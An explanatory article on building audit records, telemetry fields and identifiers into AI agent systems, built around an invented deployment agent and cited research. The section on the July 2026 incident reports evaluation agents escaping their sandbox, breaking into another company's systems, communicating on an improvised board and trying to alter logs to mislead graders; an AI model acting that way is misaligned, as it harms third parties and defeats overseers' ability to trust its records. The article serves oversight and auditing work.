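# Designing telemetry and identifiers into AI agent systems from the start

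## What an agent's record has to show

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out actions specified in the model's output and feeding the results back to it. Agents edit code, query databases, send email and issue payments. Eventually someone, such as an auditor or an engineer investigating a failure, has to find out what an agent did. That person depends on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, and on identifiers, values such as ticket numbers or account names that each pick out one thing and let a reader match entries from different systems.

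*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical situation. A company's agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for its operator. A day later the recipient complains that it revealed details that should have stayed private. People want to know what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues say that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

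In an invented example, an engineer named Maria Ochoa asks release-helper, an agent owned by the payments-platform team, to resolve ticket OPS-412 by changing a retry timeout, which is the time a program waits for an answer before sending the same request again. The next morning, some customers find they have been charged twice. The agent's change may have caused this, since a program that stops waiting too early can resend a charge that has already gone through, but nobody yet knows whether it did.

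### How an agent works, step by step

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. The harness is the software that keeps the loop going. It sends text to the model, turns the model's output into actions, and turns the outcomes back into text.

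Work begins with a request, here Maria's message. The harness puts that message into a longer text, the context, and sends it to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the contents of the context for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, the rules on permissions, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's message. The model then produces either a closing message for the user or a tool call, which contains a tool's name and arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names a shell tool, supplies a command that prints a README file, and includes its own identifier, a call ID.

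That output is only a structured request. The developer's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) runs the operation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The harness then adds the result to the context under the same call ID and queries the model again. With the README now in the context, the next output may be an edit, another search or the closing message. The cycle continues until the model produces a message without a tool call. A run is one execution of an agent from start to stop. Bolin notes that a single turn, from the user's message to the agent's answer, could include hundreds of tool calls.

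The call and its result both pass through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to write an action record, which lists the tool, the arguments and the result. The record may not cover everything the tool did, because the harness receives only what the tool returned.

An agent's closing message is only a claim about the outcome. In Bolin's example, the message reads "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but the actual outcome is the file on the disk. The conversation may not survive intact either, because Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items when it grows too long. A harness that kept only the current context would lose the text from which the model produced its earlier steps, so the harness has to save each step as it happens.

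### Logs, spans, traces and sessions

The usual definitions of telemetry come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for it. Its *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a service. The sample entry records that a web server started on a request for its front page at 13:26:23 on 23 February 2021. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of payments that fail each minute. A span covers one operation from start to end, such as a tool call that takes two seconds to edit a file. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request, across all the services involved. For example, a request to load a web page may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database, producing one trace with a span for each.

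Identifiers link spans into a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives an example with three spans named hello, hello-greetings and hello-salutations. All three have the same trace ID, and each has its own span ID. Hello-greetings and hello-salutations also record hello's span ID as their parent. Hello has no parent, so it is the root span, which covers the whole operation. A program can rebuild the tree from these fields even if the spans come from different machines, provided that the identifiers are passed along with the work. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes a calling service that sends its trace ID and span ID with the call, and a receiving service that opens a new span as a child of the caller's. The values passed this way are called the trace context.

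Since people usually exchange several messages with an agent, agent platforms add a level above the trace. In AWS's *Understand observability for agentic resources in AgentCore*, a guide to Amazon's platform for agents, a session is the complete conversation, a trace is one request-and-response cycle within it, and a span is one operation within the trace. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in its Agents API, where each session has an identifier and developers can export the traces that belong to it. Maria's conversation might nest like this:

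```
session: Maria Ochoa's conversation with release-helper
├── trace 1: her request to resolve OPS-412
│   └── root span: the whole run
│       ├── span: model call
│       ├── span: tool call, read the ticket
│       ├── span: model call
│       └── span: tool call, edit the timeout
└── trace 2: her follow-up question
    └── root span: the whole run
        └── span: model call
```

None of these levels corresponds to a task, meaning a piece of work that someone asked for. Ticket OPS-412 might take two sessions, or a colleague might pick it up a week later, and one session might deal with several tickets. A session ID therefore can't identify the task, so the record needs a separate field for the ticket number.

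### Where a web server's request log falls short

A conventional web server logs a line for each request, typically with the time, address, path and result code, and sometimes the user's account. For ordinary software, that line is fairly informative because the same code runs behind a given path each time, so an engineer can read the source to see what probably happened next. But it is not a complete record. According to OpenTelemetry, logs usually lack context, such as where a call came from, and tracing exists largely to supply it.

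With an agent, the line records much less of what happened. Maria's message might leave a single entry where it reaches the system, yet according to AWS's *AGENTPERF01-BP02 Implement comprehensive performance telemetry*, one agent request sets off chains of model calls, parallel tool calls, memory lookups and exchanges with other agents. AWS warns that infrastructure monitoring alone cannot show which of these operations made a response slow or expensive. The same problem arises in working out responsibility, because a line with a duration and a success code looks the same whether release-helper changed one setting or four.

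The source code cannot supply the missing steps, because no programmer wrote the sequence in advance. The model's output selects each tool during the run, and a second run on the same message may take different steps. Nian and colleagues give an example in which their email agent's record shows only that it queried customer records and then sent an email. The record omits that the agent first attempted a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a human approved the second attempt after the agent had altered the content. Both entries are accurate, but an auditor who has only those two cannot distinguish a clean execution from a retry that got around the policy.

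Agents also often act with permissions that belong to someone else, so the account name in a log may not identify who acted. If release-helper uses Maria's credentials, the server's log will show Maria's name whether she or the agent issued the command. Delegation can hide more. In another example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which invokes a third-party skill (a packaged add-on), which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but does not show that A began the work or that the skill was chosen during the run.

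Ordinary tracing would fix much of this if every model call and tool call had a span. It would still omit the person behind the request, the reason for each choice, and the team responsible for the agent, unless someone added fields for them.

### The six questions

For any action with an outside effect, a reader of the record should be able to answer six questions.

1. Which agent acted? The name release-helper is not enough. Reid and colleagues separate an agent's specification from the running instances of it, and several instances can be at work at once, each with its own context. The reader has to be able to find the particular run.
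2. For whom did it act? This is the requester, in this case Maria Ochoa. Elsewhere it might be a scheduled job or another system.
3. On which task? Here the answer is OPS-412. Without it, an investigator who starts from the ticket has no sure way to the run, and one who starts from the run may not find out why anyone wanted the change.
4. Through which tool, and with what result? Nian and colleagues describe a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. The log covers the action, in their terms, but nobody can recover what the action was.
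5. On what stated grounds? *What* happened does not settle *why* the agent took that step, and *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which proposes reusable designs for agent software, makes both a requirement of an audit trail, along with a link from each action to the request that triggered it.
6. Who owned the agent at the time? The owner is the named person or team answerable for it, whoever happens to be using it. Reid and colleagues ask for a responsible party who answers for the agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it. For release-helper that is the payments-platform team.

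The word "stated" matters in the fifth question because a model's account of a choice may not match what actually produced it. In Bolin's example, the model's reasoning arrives as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, so the summary is the only readable reasoning the harness can store. A decision log, the readable account of choices, grounds and approvals, has to allow for that possible mismatch.

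Nian and colleagues give an auditor five questions: what happened, in what context, whether the record allows a verdict on compliance, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list of six divides the question of responsibility into requester, agent and owner, because an investigator needs something different from each. It has no separate entry for trustworthiness, which is a property of the whole record and depends largely on who writes it.

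According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent normally writes its own log, and nothing else records each action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's log contains three emails, but the gateway that its mail must pass through recorded four. Someone who read only the agent's log would have no reason to suspect the fourth. Often the agent also records its own approvals, which is roughly like having the person who makes a payment sign it off. The action record should therefore come from the harness rather than from the model's own account of what it did. For actions that matter a good deal, a system outside the agent should keep a second record to compare it with.

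### Fixing the fields before connecting the tools

In practice, designing the record "from the start" means that the team settles the fields before it connects the first tool with outside effects (any tool that can change shared files, deploy software, send a message or move money). Release-helper could read tickets before the fields are final, but it should not be able to edit the retry timeout until they are.

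Nian and colleagues offer a small formal argument for this order of work. Suppose software can check a rule, such as one requiring the user's approval before a certain tool is used. If even one field that the check needs is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, the check returns "undecidable" instead of "comply" or "violate", however many events the log contains. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. Ten thousand recorded tool calls without an approval field can't show whether the user approved any of them, and adding the field afterwards helps only with later runs.

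AWS's first implementation step is likewise to write a telemetry schema, which lists the span types and the fields each must carry. AWS counts adding telemetry as an afterthought among the common mistakes, because the trace then breaks where work passes between agents and tools. It wants every span and custom metric to carry the agent ID, workflow, environment, task type and model ID. These fields suit guidance on performance. Someone investigating the double charges could use them to find out which agent ran and on which model, but not who made the request, which ticket it was for, or which team to call.

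A team also should not assume that its platform will emit the rest. AWS's performance guidance says the AgentCore runtime instruments agent code automatically, but the AgentCore guide says that spans appear by default only for memory resources and that developers need to instrument the agent themselves. It is safer to write down which field holds the answer to each of the six questions and which component fills it in, then inspect what a run produces. Read-only calls are a good place to try this, because a blank requester field can do little harm while release-helper still cannot change the payment code.

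## Why the record should be designed before the agent runs

Choosing the record's fields first delays release-helper, and the payments-platform team could reasonably ask what it would lose by choosing them later. Engineers routinely add logging to running software. If the first record has too little detail, they can extend it, and the agent does useful work in the meantime.

If a system doesn't record a fact when it occurs, it may be impossible to recover later. A ticket number may survive in an email or a commit message, where a patient investigator can find it, but a click on an "approve" button may leave no trace. The reason to design the record before the agent runs is to capture facts like the click.

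### A rule that needs a missing field

The missing-field argument in *Auditable Agents* concerns structural policies, which are rules that software can check against a record, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Nian and colleagues write π for the rule and L for the record. F_π is the set of fields the rule needs, and S_π is the set of steps in the run that could bear on it, including any approval steps. For a single step s, F(s; L) is the set of fields about that step that a reader can recover from the record. The outcome of the check is π(L), and ⊥ stands for "undecidable". For a run with at least one relevant step, the proposition is:

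```
If some field f in F_π is absent from F(s; L) for every s in S_π,
then π(L) = ⊥.
```

The rule can be decided only if the fields recovered from all the relevant steps together include every field in F_π. If a required field f is missing from every one of those steps, the rule can't be decided.

Suppose the payments-platform team has a rule that release-helper may deploy to production only after a member of the team has approved that particular change. On the morning of the double charges, the action record for OPS-412 looks like this:

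```
14:02:10  read_ticket   OPS-412                        ok
14:03:25  edit_file     retry timeout, 30 s to 5 s     ok
14:05:02  run_tests     payments                       passed
14:11:47  deploy        payments, production           ok
```

To apply the rule, a reviewer needs the tool, the target, the change, the time of the deployment, the approver and the time of the approval. The record has everything except the last two. The reviewer can therefore establish what release-helper deployed and when, to the second, but not whether it broke the rule. A colleague might have read and approved the change in the almost seven minutes between the tests and the deployment, but a slow build queue could also explain the gap. Maria's request does not count as an approval, since she made it before anyone had seen the change.

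A rule that is undecidable from the record may still be decidable from other evidence. If a colleague approved the deployment in a chat message that names the change, the reviewer can use that message to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues allow for this in their appendix, where they say that later analysis cannot recover a field that every entry omitted and that left no trace in the surviving content. An example is approval given by a click in the harness's own window, which released the deployment but wrote nothing to disk.

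The team needs the approver field on every deployment. The proof pools fields across steps, so one deployment with a named approver would meet its condition even if another in the same run had none. The team also needs an explicit value for "nobody approved this", because a blank could also mean that the harness failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity with whole phases of a run, such as a retry. They suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase, but they leave the problem open.

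Software won't be able to answer some questions, however good the fields are. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, which somebody has to interpret the content to apply. A reviewer also has to judge whether five seconds was a sensible timeout, and can do so only if the record includes the old and new values.

The proposition is useful as a design exercise. A team writes down each rule the agent must follow, lists the fields needed to check it, and looks for those fields in the output of a trial run. The team can do this in an afternoon before release-helper has deployed anything. If it waits a month, it will find deployments that nobody can check.

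### Recovering authorship from the text alone

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether investigators could rely on better forensics instead of a record designed in advance. They used a hard case in which several agents had each written part of a text, the logs and the agents' names were gone, and an auditor had to work out who wrote what.

Their method, implicit execution tracing, depends on how a language model writes. The model gives a score to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, and software picks the next token on the basis of those scores. The method shifts the scores slightly, in a pattern set by the agent's secret key and the few tokens just before. An auditor who holds all the keys can then calculate x_j(a), a number for how well the token at position j fits the pattern of agent a. A single token is weak evidence,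 so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

```
f(t, a) = [ x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + ... + x_(t+w-1)(a) ] / w
```

The agent with the highest average is the likely author at that point. The software tracks how far that average exceeds the second-highest and marks a boundary where the gap changes markedly.

The main experiment used conversations among four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star (one central agent communicating with the rest) or a tree. Across the nine combinations, the method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 percent of tokens to the agent that had written them. Two language models that divided up the text unaided got less than a third of the tokens right. A conventional statistical model that compares passages with a prototype of each agent, and needs no hidden signal, reached 73 to 77 percent. Two existing watermarking schemes, with a separate key for each agent,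 reached 74 to 84 percent.

A separate test measured how often an investigator could identify the agent responsible for a failure. It used Who&When, a collection of transcripts from failed multi-agent runs, each labeled with the agent and step at fault. The researchers removed the agents' names, used the hidden signals to restore them, and then applied three standard procedures for assigning blame. The procedures identified the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent without the signals.

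The two sets of figures, about 85 percent and about 23 percent, measure different things on different data, so the gap between them does not show a fall. Blame is also hard to assign even with a complete transcript. With the names left in, the same procedures were right only 33 to 54 percent of the time. The signals helped much less in finding the step where the run went wrong. Success there ranged from 4.5 to 14.7 percent with them and from 3.2 to 10.3 percent without.

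The experiment supports early design because the signals must be in the text from the moment the model generates it. Before the first run, someone must give each agent a key and keep a register of the keys. Without these, a team cannot apply the method to last month's output. The method also assumes that the agents cooperate, and heavy rewriting erodes the signal. It would not help with OPS-412, because the text that mattered was one number in a configuration file, too short to average over, and the missing fact is an approval, which no agent wrote.

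The two papers share two authors, Yi Nian and Yue Zhao. All the empirical support in *Auditable Agents* comes from its authors' own tools, as stated in its limitations section. Besides the recovery experiment, that support consists of a scanner and a gate for tool calls. The scanner reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, but a security weakness such as an unchecked input does not show that an audit field is missing. Nian and colleagues also say they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. The missing-field result follows from logic and does not depend on this evidence, but it is less certain how often real agent systems lack the fields they need.

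### How two companies matched their investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The two companies then had to work out what had happened from separate records.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events recording the attacker's actions. The company ran language-model agents over the log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Even with this detailed log, the company still did not know which model had driven the attack.

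The link emerged four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to one of the cybersecurity evaluations, but they had not yet seen a connection to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also reported that an OpenAI server's hostname and the same storage account had appeared in its investigation.

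The credentials, the hostname and the account all served as correlation keys, which are values that two systems both record and that let someone match their records. There is no indication that anyone had planned to use them that way. The episode gives some support to the case for waiting, because investigators joined two companies' records without a common trace ID. They could do so because both companies had kept raw values and the agents had used the same account and credentials in places that both could see. An agent that used a new account for each step would have left investigators less to match.

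OpenAI had made attribution harder by choosing to have many research workloads share one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. A log entry under that credential did not, by itself, show which workload had made the request. Separate credentials would have identified the workload. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this did not change the entries already in the log.

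Better identifiers would not have solved every problem, because people had noticed warning signs well before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a particular evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service had failed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response at the time.

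On 27 June, the responders already knew which evaluation was responsible but had no rule for what to do next. OpenAI has since said that it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A team designing a record for release-helper should likewise decide who gets an alert and what that person has the authority to stop.

In the same investigation, OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to mislead the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Protection against such tampering has to be in place when the entry is written. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added to an old log can reveal later changes but cannot show that the log was intact before it was signed.

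### The case for waiting

A team that chooses its fields early has to guess, and it will get some of them wrong. Nian and colleagues list central problems that remain unsolved. They do not know the minimum a record should contain about an add-on that an agent selects during a run, or how to capture a full chain of delegation without making every framework adopt the same event format. The payments-platform team is unlikely to resolve these questions in a planning meeting, and a common standard may later conflict with the field names it chooses.

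A team with two free weeks might also prefer to use them to block dangerous actions, because preventing a double charge helps customers more than an excellent record of one. If the record later proves inadequate, the team can add a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and copies the traffic, or watch the agent through the operating system. Neither necessarily requires rewriting the agent.

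*AgentSight* (2025) presents a system that monitors agents at the operating-system level. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The system observes network traffic and kernel events from outside the agent, then links the agent's exchanges with its model to their effects on the machine. Unlike the harness's own record, this outside view can reveal effects that no tool reported.

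In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) measure what such tracing can miss. Their software collects the agent software's own reports of its tool calls and, separately, observations of processes, files and network connections. When the agent declares a command, their software looks for a matching process, by default within three seconds, and links the two only if exactly one process fits.

The portable version of the software takes periodic snapshots, so it misses processes that start and finish between them. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it caught none of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds each, and 13 of 30 that lasted about 263 milliseconds. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 of the shorter ones. Missing a process can also lead the software to link a command to the wrong one. Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test record, left a single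 lookalike, and found that the software could link the command to the lookalike. Requiring exactly one match doesn't prevent this error, because the lookalike can be the only match.

The tracing also slowed the work considerably. A tiny job went from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds, with a median increase of 409 percent, though much of that may be the fixed time needed to start and stop the collector. Two longer jobs took 85 and 62 percent more time. Wong and Chen made these measurements themselves, on Linux only, with jobs that read and wrote many files and started many processes. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down much less. They do not claim that the slowdown is generally small.

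Local tracing covers only the machine it runs on. If release-helper deploys by calling a remote service, the tracer can record the connection but not what the service did next. It also can't record facts that were never in the operating system. For example, a process number doesn't show that Maria Ochoa made the request or that a colleague approved the change.

The objection about wrong guesses is sound, but it is a better argument for a modest first schema than for no schema. If the harness keeps the full arguments and results of each call, the team can later rename a field or split it in two and rebuild the old entries. Wong and Chen's software similarly writes derived links to a separate stream and leaves the original files unchanged. Converting a badly named approval field takes someone a day, but if the field never existed, the approvals are probably lost.

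### What it costs to check and record each call

One component can both block tool calls and record them, so a team doesn't have to choose between the two. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gate that members of their group built to check the model's tool calls before they run. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the team's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. In every case, it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

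Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the round trip to the gate. It added at most 14.7 milliseconds to 95% of calls and at most 23.1 to 99%. Nian and colleagues compare these delays with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. At the median delay, the gate would add about 2.5 seconds to a run of 300 tool calls, while the model would take at least five minutes to respond if each call followed a separate response.

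Mistaken alarms may be a bigger problem for a team than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, a run of 300 harmless calls would produce three or four false alarms, and each might stop the agent or take up a reviewer's time. The timing figures do not include the time a person spends thinking, and storing complete arguments and outputs also has drawbacks.

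According to Nian and colleagues, Aegis's traces identify the component that made a call and its session, but not the whole chain of delegation behind it, so the team would still have to supply the requester and the ticket for release-helper. The delay measurements come from the group that built the gate, so a team should time its own calls before relying on those figures. Even if the true delay were ten times longer, it would be small compared with the time the model takes.

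### What a team can still add late

The payments-platform team can sort its missing information by asking whether another system kept it. The answer often differs between past and future runs.

| Missing from the record | For past runs | For future runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket number | Often recoverable from the text of the request or from the commit | Add a field |
| Owner at the time | Recoverable if the agent register, the list of agents and their owners, keeps dated entries | Store the owner with each run |
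| Readable summary | Someone can write it from the stored steps, but cannot add reasons that nobody stored | Write it during the run |
| Arguments and results | Lost unless the tool kept its own log | Record them in the harness or a proxy |
| Which agent used a shared credential | Mostly inference from times and network addresses | Give each agent its own credential |
| Approval | Lost unless it left a message, a comment or a review | Record it on every call that needs one |
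| Processes and files touched | Lost unless the operating system logged them | Add tracing and accept the slowdown |
| Assurance that nobody altered the log | Not available for the period before protection began | Protect each entry as the harness writes it |

The table omits dashboards, search tools and most reports, which are usually the visible part of an observability project, because a team can build them at any time from stored data. The approval field is easy to leave out of a first release because it has no visible benefit until somebody asks about an approval.

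The table also suggests that the early design can be small. Before release-helper's first deployment, the team needs to record the requester, ticket, run, owner, approval and full tool call somewhere the agent cannot edit. It does not need a final naming scheme or a map of every process.

### If the agent is already running

Many teams will start this work with an agent that has already been deploying code for months. They should first save the evidence that is disappearing fastest. If release-helper were in that position, the payments-platform team could suspend its permission to deploy, let it keep reading tickets and proposing changes, and then work through these steps.

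1. Stop deleting logs. Harness logs, tool logs and gateway logs often expire on different schedules, and the shortest one sets the deadline. Copy them to a place where the agent cannot write, and sign the copies so that later changes will show. When OpenAI took its compromised package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the service's storage, which is a sensible precedent.

2. Give the agent its own credential. Each day on a shared one adds entries that nobody can sort afterwards, and the change does not have to wait for a new schema.

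3. Put a recording gate in front of the tools with outside effects, starting with deployment. Save the complete call and its result, even if the fields are untidy. If the agent has twenty tools and only three can change anything outside it, those three come first.

4. Add the requester, the ticket and the approval, and set the gate to refuse any call where a required value is blank. Restore the permission to deploy only when this works. A field that people can skip will be empty on the hurried evening when it matters.

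5. Consider operating-system tracing for agents that run shell commands, where a single tool call may start many processes. Measure the slowdown on real work first. It may be reasonable to trace only the riskier jobs.

6. Fill in the old runs last, and label every reconstructed value. Wong and Chen mark each link that their software guesses as inferred and non-causal, and keep the observations behind it. The team could do the same for an old run by entering "OPS-412, inferred from the text of the request" in the ticket field. If it finds no evidence of an approval, it should enter "unknown", since a guess would look just like a recorded approval to whoever reads the log next.

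## Choosing identifiers for agent, user, tool, task and request

A field for the requester or the ticket is useful only if everyone who fills it in means the same thing by it. Even the name "release-helper" could refer to the product that the payments-platform team maintains, the version the team deployed last week, or the copy that was working for Maria Ochoa at 14:11.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an attribute as an identifier within a given group of agents if every agent has a value for it and no two agents share a value. The name "release-helper" meets this definition among the company's products, but not among copies of release-helper running at the same time, because they all share the name.

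### The agent, its version and the running instance

The agent ID identifies the product. The team creates the ID once, when adding the agent to the register, and keeps it until the agent is retired. Nobody should reuse the ID after that, because old records would seem to describe the new agent. It should not contain the name of the model, the version or the owning team, since these can change while users still regard the agent as the same one. Without an agent ID, an investigator can't collect all the records of what release-helper has done.

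The release process gives each combination of code, instructions and settings its own version. A version is only what *Who is the 'I' in AI?* calls a partial identifier, which narrows the search to a group without singling out a member. If forty copies of version 2.8.0 ran on the same afternoon, the version shows which code they had, but not which copy changed the timeout.

An instance is one working copy of the system, with its own context. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a context window and the user who started it, which makes it roughly the same as one chat session. The paper distinguishes between instances because copies of the same system can behave differently through a user's instructions, an attacker's interference or a malfunction. The harness creates the instance ID when it opens a new context, and the ID lasts as long as that context continues.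 The paper tentatively suggests keeping the ID when the harness saves a conversation and reloads it the next day, since the earlier context still affects what the agent does.

An instance may outlast a run. Maria's request to resolve OPS-412 and her follow-up question go to the same instance but cause two runs.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for AI telemetry, has fields for an agent's ID, name and version but none for its instance. According to the TianPan.co engineering blog post *Agent Identifiability*, the standard agent ID usually holds a value issued by the model's vendor, so teams have to add their own instance field.

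*AI Identity*, a survey published in 2026, points out that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can copy them and run many instances at once. This matters a good deal when a company deals with strangers' agents, but less to the payments-platform team, whose own harness opens every context and can number each one.

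### The user

The user ID identifies the requester. The company's account directory already has an ID for Maria. The harness should copy it from her login, not from the text of her message, where anybody could type her name. A scheduled job that starts the agent needs an ID too.

DuploCloud's *Tracing and Observability*, a guide to a framework for building agents, uses an email address as the user ID in one example and mentions an ID from the login system as the alternative. The login system's ID is better because an email address puts personal information in every log entry, and it may change when someone marries or be reassigned to a new employee with the same name. An account number such as usr-2087 avoids these problems if the directory never reassigns it. The number has to stay on record after the account is closed, because someone may need to find out who requested a deployment after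 that person has left the company.

### The task and the request

The team can use the existing ticket number, OPS-412, as the task ID. For work without a ticket, the harness needs to create a task ID. The ID stays in use until somebody finishes the work, perhaps weeks and several conversations later. It should not include the ticket's title, since people edit titles and sometimes put customers' names in them. Without a task ID, two sessions on the same ticket look unrelated.

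A request ID identifies one message or call that starts the agent working or asks it to continue. The component that first receives the message or call should create the ID. DuploCloud's example program takes the ID from a header of the incoming web request and generates a random one if the header is missing. The ID stays in active use until the agent has answered, and it should not contain any of the message's text.

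Suppose Maria asks release-helper to change the timeout, and an hour later asks whether the change has gone out. If the harness recorded an edit under her second message, a reviewer would want to know why a question had led to a change. Both messages have the same session ID, so only the request ID shows which message led to which action.

### The tool and the tool call

A tool ID names a function that the agent can call. Whoever connects the tool to the harness assigns the ID, which lasts as long as the tool is available. Two suppliers may each offer a tool called "deploy", so the ID should include the source, as in payments-ci/deploy. It should never include arguments or an access key. Engineers copy tool names into dashboards and error messages, which would expose the key.

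Each invocation also needs a tool call ID. If release-helper deploys twice in one run, both entries have the same tool ID, so a reader needs the call ID to match each result to its arguments. The harness should create its own call ID and store it beside the one in the model's output, because the provider may change its ID format or the team may change providers.

### How many of each

| One | May have many | Example |
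|---|---|---|
| Agent | Versions | Release-helper 2.7.0 and 2.8.0 |
| Version | Instances | Two engineers use 2.8.0 at the same time |
| Instance | Runs | Maria's request and her follow-up question |
| User | Requests | Maria asks about several tickets |
| Task | Requests | Maria starts OPS-412 and a colleague continues it |
| Request | Runs | The harness crashes and starts the work again |
| Run | Tool calls | Read, edit, test, deploy |
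| Tool | Tool calls | Every deployment by any agent |
| Tool call | Attempts | The harness resends a call that got no answer |

User and task have separate rows because their relationship is many-to-many. Maria works on many tasks, and several people may work on OPS-412. The harness therefore has to store the user ID with each request. If it stored the user only with the task, a colleague's instruction would appear under Maria's name.

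DuploCloud's framework passes user, session, run and request identifiers through the system. These are enough to follow a conversation, but none identifies the agent, tool or ticket.

### Parent identifiers for sub-agents

Release-helper might start a sub-agent to run the tests while it edits the configuration. The sub-agent has its own context, so the harness gives it new instance and run IDs. The harness copies the user, task and request IDs from the parent, and records the parent's instance ID in a separate field. An investigator who finds a strange action by the sub-agent can follow that field back to release-helper and to Maria's message.

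TianPan.co recommends also storing the reason for starting the sub-agent, chosen from a fixed list that includes entries such as "tool_failure_retry". Engineers can then search for every sub-agent that was started because another one had failed. In the post's hypothetical example, an engineer opens a trace after a complaint and finds 340 spans, nearly all with one of three generic names, then spends an hour matching timestamps and ends up with only a guess.

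The parent spans in a trace follow the nesting of operations, which may not match which agent delegated the work. A retry can appear beside the failed attempt instead of beneath it, and a sub-agent's spans can lie several levels below those of the agent that started it. TianPan.co therefore advises recording both the parent span and the delegating agent.

An instance can also have more than one parent. Chan and colleagues consider software that combines several existing instances into a new one. They would give the new instance its own ID and link it to each of the originals, so the parent field should accept a list.

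### What stays the same on a retry

"Retry" covers several events, and they need different treatment.

| What happens | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| The harness resends a tool call that got no answer | Tool call ID | Attempt number |
| The model's output repeats a call after an error | Run ID | Tool call ID |
| The harness crashes and resumes from the saved context | Instance and request IDs | Run ID |
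| Maria sends the same message again | Session and task IDs | Request and run IDs |
| Maria continues from two versions of one answer | Task ID | Instance ID, with a link to the original |

Keeping the call ID when the harness resends a call can prevent damage as well as confusion, because the receiving service can recognise the ID and return the first result instead of repeating the work. Many payment services accept a value for this purpose, called an idempotency key. This may also be relevant to the double charges. If the payment program had sent the same key with both attempts and the service had honoured it, a shorter timeout would have produced repeated messages but not repeated charges.

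Two sources give different advice on when to create a new instance ID because they address different cases. Chan and colleagues, who count a regenerated response as a new instance, are concerned with branches that can both go on working without affecting each other. In the TianPan.co blog post, an agent keeps its instance ID when it tries again after a reviewer rejects its output, and the new attempt replaces the old one. A team can follow both sources by creating a new instance ID only when two branches continue, and by numbering the attempts in every other case.

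*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) describes a way to check rules for identifiers. The team writes down when two records refer to the same thing, then compares that rule with how the software groups the records. If the software separates two records that the rule groups together, such as two attempts by the same agent under different instance IDs, that shows a mismatch. Ordinary consistency checks can miss it because each record may be correct on its own.

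A system can also pass this test and fail later without any change to the software. If someone marks OPS-409 as a duplicate of OPS-412, records that the team correctly kept apart now belong to one task, and a search for either number will miss the records filed under the other unless a record links the two. The test detects records that the software wrongly separates, but it doesn't detect two agents that share an ID by accident, so that needs another check.

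### What to version beside the identifiers

An agent's version number covers only what the team deploys, and the provider may change the underlying model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for experiments that change one part of an agent's setup at a time. TRACE records both the model name the harness requested and the name the provider reported for each run, because the requested name may not always lead to the same model.

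OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model name a program requests and the name the provider reports. In its examples, a program requests "gpt-4" and the provider reports "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later points "gpt-4" at a newer release, only the reported name changes. TianPan.co mistakenly recommends the requested name as evidence that a provider switched models overnight, but that name would stay the same. The reported name is only the provider's statement, so neither field would show a change if the provider altered a model and kept its name.

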